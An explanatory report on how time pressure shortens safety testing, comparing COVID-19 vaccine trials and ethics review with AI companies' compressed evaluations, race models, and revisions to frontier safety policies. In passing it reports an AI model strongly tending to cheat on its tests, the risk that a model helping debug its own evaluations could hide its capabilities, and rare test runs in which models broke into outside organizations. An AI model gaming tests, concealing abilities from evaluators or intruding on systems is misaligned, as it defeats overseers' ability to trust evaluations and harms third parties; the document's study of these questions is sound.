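Some of the waiting was also scientifically necessary. Doubling the number of volunteers in a vaccine trial roughly halves the wait for enough cases, because the expected number of cases is roughly the number of volunteers times each person's monthly chance of falling ill times the number of months. But a side effect that takes six weeks to appear will take six weeks whether the trial has 300 people or 30,000.

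The FDA authorized the first two COVID-19 vaccines after their trials had followed volunteers for a median of about two months, a minimum the agency had set before the results came in. An application for a full license typically includes at least six months of data. The FDA told GAO that most side effects appear within a month and a half of vaccination. Two months of follow-up could still miss later ones, so the trials continued after authorization.

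Finding very rare side effects takes more people rather than more time. Early monitoring found severe allergic reactions after about 11 in every million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, mostly within 15 minutes. At that rate, a trial that gave 40,000 doses would produce fewer than one such case on average. Only monitoring during widespread use was likely to show how common these reactions were.

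Some of the time saved under Operation Warp Speed came from reduced testing rather than better scheduling. One company told GAO that the emergency had left it no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it chose a dose with the best chance of working and accepted that this might be more than people needed. If a smaller dose would have worked, the same factories could have protected more people. Some companies also relied on animal studies that did not follow the FDA's formal laboratory standards, or on studies of earlier vaccines built in the same way. One had more than ten such toxicology studies, which makes skipping another easier to defend.

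### Ethics review in days instead of months

Ethics committees sped up too. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, 2021) compared 28 COVID-19 studies with 443 ordinary studies from the year before. The median time from a complete application to a decision was 10.5 days for the COVID-19 studies and 98 days for the others. The committees' own time fell from 50 days to 8, so researchers must also have answered questions faster.

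Committees saved much of the time by reducing how long applications sat waiting. Seven of the 16 committees with a fast procedure set up special subcommittees, and one representative described meeting whenever one or two applications came in. Members were at home and easy to reach, even at weekends, and much ordinary research was on hold. Many committees also started work on incomplete files and let researchers send signatures and minor documents later, as long as everything arrived before final approval.

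It is harder to say whether the reviews were as good. Of 21 committee representatives, 19 said they were as good as ordinary reviews, but only 13 said they were as strict, and four said they were less strict. This may be because the committees relaxed mainly about paperwork. Eight representatives said they had weighed administrative matters differently, while only one said so about ethical matters. The committees also rejected two of the 28 COVID-19 studies and none of the 443 ordinary ones, which suggests they weren't approving COVID-19 studies automatically, although a third of the representatives thought those applications were worse than usual. But the representatives were all judging their own work, and IJkema and colleagues came from an ethics committee themselves.

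*A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, 2021) covers 822 applications at 11 institutions. Full-committee review took an average of 15.8 days, compared with 40.3 in an earlier survey of other institutions. Only about 5% of the applications went to a full committee, and just over half were exempt from review, probably because so many were social science. Taylor and colleagues read documents from 194 of the studies and found that the committees raised their usual concerns. They had no earlier reviews for comparison and did not try to judge overall quality.

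Researchers also caused some of the delays. *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees*, a study from Kenya, found that the national committee there took a median of 19 days to give its first comments on COVID-19 studies, compared with about two months before the pandemic. Researchers then took a median of 24 days to reply. Giving some studies priority can also delay others. Five of the 21 Dutch representatives said that ordinary research had waited longer.

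*Research ethics review during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salamanca-Buentello, Katz and colleagues, 2024) is the widest survey, with about 200 respondents from 48 countries, nearly half of them British. Respondents described reviews shrinking from weeks or months to a few days. In rich countries, 14% of respondents said their committees had faced outside pressure to approve or reject particular studies, compared with 34% in poorer ones. The most common complaint was pressure to rush studies through. One committee refused its government's request to approve a placebo-controlled vaccine trial when six vaccines already had emergency authorization.

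Among respondents whose committees had changed their existing procedures, only 24% said anyone had formally evaluated the changes. There is good evidence that review became faster, but little evidence on whether it stayed as careful, partly because so few committees checked.

### Compressed testing at AI companies

The public evidence about AI companies is thinner. Most of it comes from anonymous staff and company statements, and it seldom shows which steps a company shortened.

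In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the *New York Times* reported on an internal Google presentation about launching AI products faster. According to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s (2023) summary of the report, the company proposed a "green lane" that would shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. The *Times* also reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews. Those reviews would not be independent, however long they took.

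Reporters saw the presentation, which dates from the time, so it is fairly strong evidence that Google planned faster reviews because of competition. It doesn't show how many reviews Google shortened. Employees later gave a similar account in Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), saying that leaders had declared a "code red" by December 2022 and decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment." Google spokesperson Lily Lin told Fortune (2023) that the company continued to test its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe," but she was answering a question about a possible chatbot and did not address the green lane.

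The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* cited three people familiar with the matter who said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests in OpenAI's new frontier safety framework to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

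A representative of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests confirmed that they took place in a single week. The representative said a week was enough, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had since agreed not to do it that way again. A company spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and promised more time in future. The stated reason for the hurry, the launch date, was commercial, and nobody quoted in the article mentioned short timelines.

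Some of what OpenAI did resembles Operation Warp Speed. The team held practice runs beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. Leaders also agreed in April that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was sensible because it let the company keep its launch date without having to release the new model. But OpenAI also warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that it would have limited time to analyze them, and practice runs could not make up for that.

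Outside testers also had limited time. American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its December 2024 release, during what NIST, the US standards agency, called "a limited period of pre-deployment access." According to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, METR, the testing partner, had notably less time with o3, the next major model, and said that longer testing usually gives fuller results. METR still found that o3 had a strong tendency to cheat on its tests.

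In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. People involved in the newer tests called them less thorough, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, and sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. These accounts are good evidence that testing time shrank. OpenAI's motive is less certain and closer to an inference, because the explanation came from anonymous sources and OpenAI did not confirm it.

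OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If a computer now runs in a day what people used to do in a month, the faster tests may be just as thorough. But the *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had used only older, less capable models for a test in which it gives a model extra training on a dangerous subject to see what a determined person could get out of it. Automation does not explain why a company would leave a test out. OpenAI responded that no standard required such training and that it disclosed its methods.

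Critics also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested "checkpoints," unfinished versions of a model, instead of the version it released. OpenAI said the two versions were nearly identical. Testing a checkpoint while developers finish the model is a form of parallel work, and it is reasonable if someone then checks that the last changes made no difference.

A source quoted by Windows Central said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of work. That is a good reason to worry that a test lasting a few days would miss such capabilities, though better tools or more testers might have found them sooner.

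OpenAI declared its own "code red" on December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best on several measures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Sam Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT in an internal memo and told staff to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising. GPT-5.2 followed on December 11. The Verge had reported that competition led OpenAI to move the release up from later in the month, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve the model.

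Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, denied that the company had rushed. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), executives said they had worked on GPT-5.2 for "many months," and Simo said it was safer than earlier models. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Simo also told reporters the release was not a direct result of the code red. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described a code red as a way to focus staff on one goal and said OpenAI had declared several.

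The memo was written at the time and shows urgency about a product. Only outsiders have inferred that this urgency shortened any safety test, and the inference is fairly weak. The employees who wanted a delay reportedly wanted a better model, which could mean many things. OpenAI also postponed an "adult mode" it had promised for December while it worked on telling teenagers from adults.

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyze the results and "fix issues under time pressure." A model with harmful goals could use such access to hide what it can do. Anthropic also warned that if schedules stayed compressed, teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

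The evidence here is stronger than in any of the OpenAI cases because Anthropic itself cited time pressure in a document written at the time. But it concerns how Anthropic did the work and does not show that the company dropped a test. Anthropic judged the risk low because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The first reason does not depend on evaluations of Opus 4.6, but the second is partly circular if those evaluations used software that the model had helped to repair.

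### Which AI tests need time

OpenAI's claim about automation is true of some tests and false of others. Suppose a test consists of *N* separate runs, each taking time *L*, and the company has *M* machines. The whole test takes

*L* × *N*/*M*, with *N*/*M* rounded up to a whole number.

Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on a set of 89 programming tasks 15 times each, for a total of 1,335 runs. If each run took an hour, one machine would need about 56 days, while 1,335 machines working in parallel would need an hour. Anthropic still spread the runs over three batches at different times to even out variation.

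Extra machines also help testers find rare behavior. Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations in about one of every 23,500 test runs. A tester needs about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behavior that rare at least once, which is practical only with automation.

But the total can never fall below *L*. If an agent takes three days to finish a task, a thousand machines can run it a thousand times at once, but the results will still take three days. Only a faster model or a shorter task would reduce that time, and a shorter task may not reveal what testers want to know, such as whether an agent drifts from its instructions after two days of work.

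| Kind of test | What more computers or staff can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated questions and short tasks | Run almost all of them at once | Checking surprising results |
| Long agent tasks | Run more of them at once | The length of the longest task |
| Attacks by human experts (red-teaming) | Cover more subjects at once | Learning how the model behaves and following up what turns up |
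| Trials of whether a model helps people do something dangerous | Study more people at once | Each participant's own work |
| Observation after a limited release | Reveal rare problems sooner, if more people use the model | Problems that develop over weeks or months |

Adding people can shorten red-teaming only to a point. Ten experts can try more attacks in a week than one can, but a good attack often builds on an earlier one, and few people are experts in subjects such as biological weapons. Any fix also changes the model slightly, so somebody should test it again.

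The automation argument gets weaker with each generation of models because the slower tests are becoming more important. Even a company that fully automates its old tests still has to wait for the most important evidence. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's existing cybersecurity tests that the company could no longer use them to track progress. Its scores had also risen to about the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could fully do that job. The company expected to depend more on expert judgment in future.

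A company could find out whether automation misses problems by putting one model through both the old, slow process and the new, fast one, with separate teams, and comparing what each team found. The slow process would delay that model's release unless the company chose a model already in use. If the fast team found everything the slow team did, OpenAI's argument would be much stronger.

Limited release lets a company observe a model in use before everyone has it. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, only with selected partners. In June Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group, according to The Information. He said that the federal government had asked for this and would approve access "customer by customer." He also called the limited release the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

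A small group of expert customers may never run into the problems that ordinary users would, and some of those problems develop slowly. Simo listed emotional reliance among the dangers that GPT-5.2 handled better. Testers can measure in an afternoon how a model answers a lonely person, but they need months to find out whether people come to depend on it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only a month after its previous update, and at that pace it would release three more models during a three-month study.

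## The argument that a rival will not wait

While a company spends three months studying one model, its competitors may release several. The company's leaders can then argue that holding back is pointless, because people will face the same danger from somebody else's product. They can even argue that holding back does harm, because a careful company that falls behind loses influence to less careful ones.

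Anthropic warned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Its chief executive, Amodei, makes a similar argument about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the field to slow down but opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

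Short timelines make the argument more persuasive, since a company that falls behind would have less time to catch up, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A company that expected to have decades could still fear losing to a rival, and one that expected to have a year could slow down if all its competitors did too.

### How the race model works

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of how a race can lead sensible people to take extreme risks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

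The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5 on both sides. If both chose complete safety, the leader would win and its AI would work, so the leader would get 1 and the second team 0.5. But the second team could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.7. Its AI would then have almost a 70% chance of working, which gives the team an expected payoff of nearly 0.7 instead of 0.5. The leader anticipates this and lowers its own safety to stay ahead. The second team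 then considers going lower still, and this continues until overtaking is no longer worth the risk.

To find that point, let the leader's safety be *s*. The second team can win only by going below *s* − 0.3, for a payoff of about *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.5*s*. These are equal when *s* is 0.6. The leader therefore wins at a safety level of 0.6, with a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and the expected payoffs are 0.6 for the leader and 0.3 for the second team. Both teams would do better if both took full precautions, but neither can bring that about alone.

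When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.3 or less, the same lead allows complete safety.

A team does not choose how far ahead it is, so Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. When *µ* is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible lead in capability. In that case, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

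| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

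In the model, the race is safest when teams know least about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak and a leader that knows a rival is close behind both have a reason to take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. AI companies in 2026 can compare their models on public tests, which would make the race more dangerous in this model.

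### What the result depends on

All the teams in the model care equally about avoiding a disaster and differ only in capability. The model explains how careful people could end up taking terrible risks, but it doesn't show that a careful company does any good by joining the race. To show that, the company would need evidence that its rival is much less careful.

Several other assumptions lead the teams to take more risks. The first team to finish takes the whole prize, and every precaution slows a team down. Each team decides once, with no law to restrain it and no way to make a binding agreement. The public, which would suffer most from a disaster, has no say.

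Companies can gain from being careful. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top," in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This is his account of his own company's influence, but if staff and customers prefer a careful developer, there is less reason to assume that safety only slows a company down.

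Later models replace the single decision with a series of them. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers move towards their goal in many steps and choose at each one whether to follow safety rules. Following them takes money and time. When the goal is close, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and society is worse off. When it is far away, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, so strict rules could do harm. Companies that believe in short timelines may therefore behave like developers who are close to the goal, even if their timelines are wrong.

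*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a similar race, in which the chance of disaster rises with the number of times the winner skipped precautions. Some developers in the model influence many more competitors than others do. In that case, regulators might change everyone's behavior by focusing on a few influential companies.

Repeated decisions can also reverse the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. A slower pace is harder to sustain when the firms' capabilities are hidden. That makes sense if each firm holds back only while it believes the other is too. The 2013 model has no restraint to maintain, so knowing about a rival can only provoke a team.

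In a race game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A game can't reproduce the stakes at an AI company, but the result suggests that people become less careful when they are losing, even if their view of the danger hasn't changed.

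One way to reduce the pressure is to make losing less damaging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the 2013 model to companies that commit in advance to share their profits if those profits become enormous. A company that came second would then lose less, which has much the same effect as lowering the enmity.

### Sputnik V

Russia's approval of a COVID-19 vaccine in August 2020 tested whether one careless competitor forces others to follow. The health ministry registered Sputnik V on August 11, before the large trial had begun. Researchers had tried it on 76 people, without a placebo group. Kirill Dmitriev, whose state investment fund paid for the vaccine, had predicted that "Russia will have got there first" and compared the vaccine to the first satellite.

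The main Western regulators did not follow. On the day of the announcement the American health secretary, Alex Azar, said that the point was not to be first. Four weeks later nine Western vaccine makers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. In October the FDA published its requirement for about two months of follow-up, despite resistance from the White House that owed more to the coming election than to Russia.

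Some regulators did accept less evidence. Belarus and Argentina approved Sputnik V in December 2020, before its developers had published results from the large trial, and Hungary approved it in January. But these countries wanted to buy the Russian vaccine rather than compete with it. India approved a vaccine of its own in January 2021 without results showing that it worked, though it is hard to tell whether Russia's example influenced that decision. China had allowed limited use of unproven vaccines before Russia acted.

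Russia gained little from being first. It began mass vaccination in Moscow on December 5, 2020, three days before Britain started giving people a vaccine that had completed a large trial. Sputnik V probably worked well. Its developers reported in *The Lancet* in February 2021 that it was 91.6% effective in a trial of about 20,000 people, though outside scientists found inconsistencies in the data. Neither the European Union's regulator nor the World Health Organization ever approved it.

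In the race model's terms, enmity between vaccine makers was low. A Russian vaccine that worked would have saved lives everywhere, and demand was so great that the second and third companies to finish could still sell everything they made. Regulators also had no product to sell, whereas AI companies do, and some of their leaders believe that whoever builds the most powerful systems first will have a lasting advantage. The Sputnik V case therefore disproves the general claim that others must follow a careless competitor, but it is weaker evidence about a race in which coming second seems disastrous.

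### Anthropic's emergency clause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. It promised to pause if its models became more dangerous before the required safeguards were ready. But the original wording, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency." This could apply, for example, if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic said it would consult governments first and make its case public as far as possible.

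In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But the exception, now in a footnote, was much wider. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The exception no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

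This change was easy to miss. The policy's changelog has a long list of the "most notable changes" in version 2 that omits the wider exception. The commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards also appeared at the start of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite.

In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors did. Many of the stronger protections that future models might need became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to delay its most capable models in only two situations:

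- It has a clear lead, and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
- All competitors with similar models can make such an argument, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race with a less careful company, which is the situation people worry about most. The first promise also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. That condition closely resembles the race model, in which the leader takes only the precautions its lead allows.

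Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen," but said it was likely enough to prepare for. In 2023 Anthropic would have needed an actual emergency to loosen its rules, but by 2026 the prospect of a competitor moving ahead was enough for it to remove the pause commitment permanently.

After readers asked whether the company could still choose to pause, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could, and said this had always been true. Anthropic went a little further in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, saying it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the policy does not cover. It still listed that version as current on December 2. The new wording is a useful statement of intent, but Anthropic could consider a pause and decide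 against it without breaking any promise.

### OpenAI's version of the clause

OpenAI added its own clause on competitors to the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy. The clause allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer built or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

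| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | A clearly bad actor brings the world close to catastrophe | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Nothing: there is no longer a general promise to pause |
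| What the company may do | Substantially loosen its restrictions | Lower its required safeguards | Lower its required safeguards, but not to the other developer's level | Continue, except in the two situations where it promises to delay |
| What it promises in return | To consult governments and publish its case where possible | To admit the overall risk and press for regulation | To announce the change and share evidence that its safeguards are still stronger | To publish regular reports on risk, including a comparison with competitors if it relies on one |

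OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception in two ways. It required the competitor to have acted already, whereas Anthropic could act on a prediction. It also required OpenAI to remain safer than that competitor. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met these conditions, and outsiders would find it hard to check how the two companies' private safeguards compared.

### Reasons for dropping the pause

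Anthropic's main stated reason for rewriting its policy in 2026 was competition. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the planned safeguards alone, and that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this option because it "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

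Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a separate post. According to Williams and Freund, he accepted that abandoning the implied promise to pause was the biggest change. He emphasized how much effort the existing safeguards had taken and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely." Anthropic also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any company's promise to act on its own test results has this flaw. Anthropic could also have fixed this by letting outside evaluators decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

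Williams and Freund, giving their own views on the website of the think tank GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, they wrote, it could pause and fall behind, use the exception while still appearing to have a firm commitment, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow. They worried less than others about losing the promise, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

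But they thought dropping the commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise would have brought intense public scrutiny, and they doubted that admitting high risk in a report would do the same. They also said Anthropic had let people believe the old commitment was firmer than it was. They added that if Anthropic really thinks competition is the problem, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

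Their case for honesty is partly persuasive, because a promise that nobody expects a company to keep gives the public false comfort. But an advance commitment is useful because it makes changing course under pressure embarrassing, and Anthropic removed this one before the pressure it described had arrived.

Harsher criticism came on November 18, 2026, when a statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the company's decision to drop the pause commitment. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. That number shows how much trust Anthropic had lost, though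 it is little evidence of how dangerous the company's models are.

### How careless is the rival?

Suppose a careful company could build a powerful system with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If it reduced its precautions, that chance would fall to 70%, but its chance of finishing before its only rival would rise from 40% to 60%. As in the race model, only the winner's safety affects whether disaster occurs.

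| Chance that the rival's system would be safe | Overall chance of safety if the company stays careful | Overall chance if it cuts precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 50% |
| 30% | 54% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% | 62% |

Cutting precautions helps only if the rival's system has less than a 30% chance of being safe, while the company's own would still have a 70% chance. The rival would have to be much less careful than the company. If the rival also cut its precautions and restored the original odds of winning, the company's decision would have made everyone less safe.

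A company seldom knows how long its rival will need, and it has a commercial reason to underestimate the time. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, although Germany was nowhere near having one. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is also likely to make developers more secretive, which would make such mistakes harder to correct.

The same work cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But a company near the front of the race needs to know how careful its closest competitors are, and a small project that dismisses safety may never catch up.

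The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023) that the industry uses fear of China to resist regulation. In this account, politicians treat the success of a few American companies as a national interest and see any rule that slows them as helping China. The industry's interest in this argument doesn't make it false, and China does have capable AI developers. But the argument doesn't explain why an American company should loosen its rules in response to another American company, since Congress could slow both with one law.

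Restraint may also cost companies less than they fear. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next model by six weeks in November 2026. Investors may have been reacting to something else, and a leading company can afford a short delay much more easily than an open-ended pause.

### One company's exception and the next

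Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework to describe some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless other companies adopted them too. OpenAI added its clause two months later, and Anthropic adopted the language of industry-wide recommendations in 2026. Each change made the next one easier to defend, though the order of events doesn't prove that any company copied another, since all faced the same competition. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's latest changes as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting its new reports.

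OpenAI's lower limit would only partly prevent this. For example, three companies might have safeguards that score 90, 80 and 40 out of 100. If the first two follow a rule that lets them fall to just above the least careful company, both could end up at 41. Each could truthfully say that it was still safer than the competitor it was responding to. OpenAI's additional condition, that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, should stop the decline earlier, but the company that wants to lower its safeguards also judges whether it meets that condition.

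### Shared limits

A rule that binds every competitor could remove the problem, because no company would fall behind by obeying it. In the earlier two-team example, if both teams took full precautions, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the second team's from 0.3 to 0.5. With an enmity of 1, though, the second team would get nothing either way and would have no reason to agree, so the fiercest rivals, who most need an agreement, may be the hardest to persuade.

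OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested common limits on November 22, 2026. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits." That seems too harsh, since a rule can be useful even if its limits change over time. But Pachocki left the first limit for the industry to set, and companies could argue about the number for a long time while their models improved.

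They would also have to agree on how to measure it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models break text into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 150, their average losses per piece are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second model would look much closer to a limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this problem, but companies would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

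Any agreement would need someone to check that companies kept to it. In the two-team example, the second team gets 0.5 if both take full precautions but almost 0.7 if it secretly cuts its precautions and wins. If inspectors could disqualify a cheating team and impose a penalty worth 0.2, they would have to catch at least half of all cheating to make it unprofitable, and more if the penalty were smaller.

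Existing agreements are much weaker than this. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it created no legally binding rules. Audits could still give companies better information about one another, which would make it harder to justify lower standards with guesses about a competitor.

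Amodei has proposed legislation that would go further, with mandatory risk assessments, audits, evaluators based inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A law could punish companies that cheat and protect those that agree to slow down from antitrust charges. But an American law would not bind a developer in China, so people who fear China most would still want a treaty or some other way to check what happens there.

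## How hurry affects judgement and dissent

Anyone checking whether companies kept to shared limits would depend on employees who notice a problem and are willing to report it. Hurry makes noticing and reporting problems harder, because people with a deadline can overlook a danger in front of them, and someone who raises a doubt just before a launch can look like an obstacle.

### Experiments on time pressure

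The best-known experiment on hurry is *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, which the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk, either on jobs for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps an injured man whom others have passed by. Before each student set out, an assistant told him how much time he had. On the way, each student passed an accomplice of the researchers, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

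| What the assistant said | Students | Share who offered help |
|---|---|---|
| There were a few minutes to spare | 8 | 63% |
| The people in the other building were ready | 22 | 45% |
| The student was already late | 10 | 10% |

Sixteen of the 40 students helped. The group sizes shown are inferred from that total and the published percentages. Students on their way to talk about the parable helped somewhat more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

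Darley and Batson attributed the hurried students' behaviour to conflicting obligations rather than callousness. Some had noticed the man but also knew that somebody else was waiting for them. Batson and other colleagues tested this explanation in 1978 and found that hurry mattered most when students believed the experimenter badly needed their results. The 1978 finding is more relevant to AI companies, where many people believe that a great deal depends on their finishing first.

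Only one of the ten hurried students helped, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

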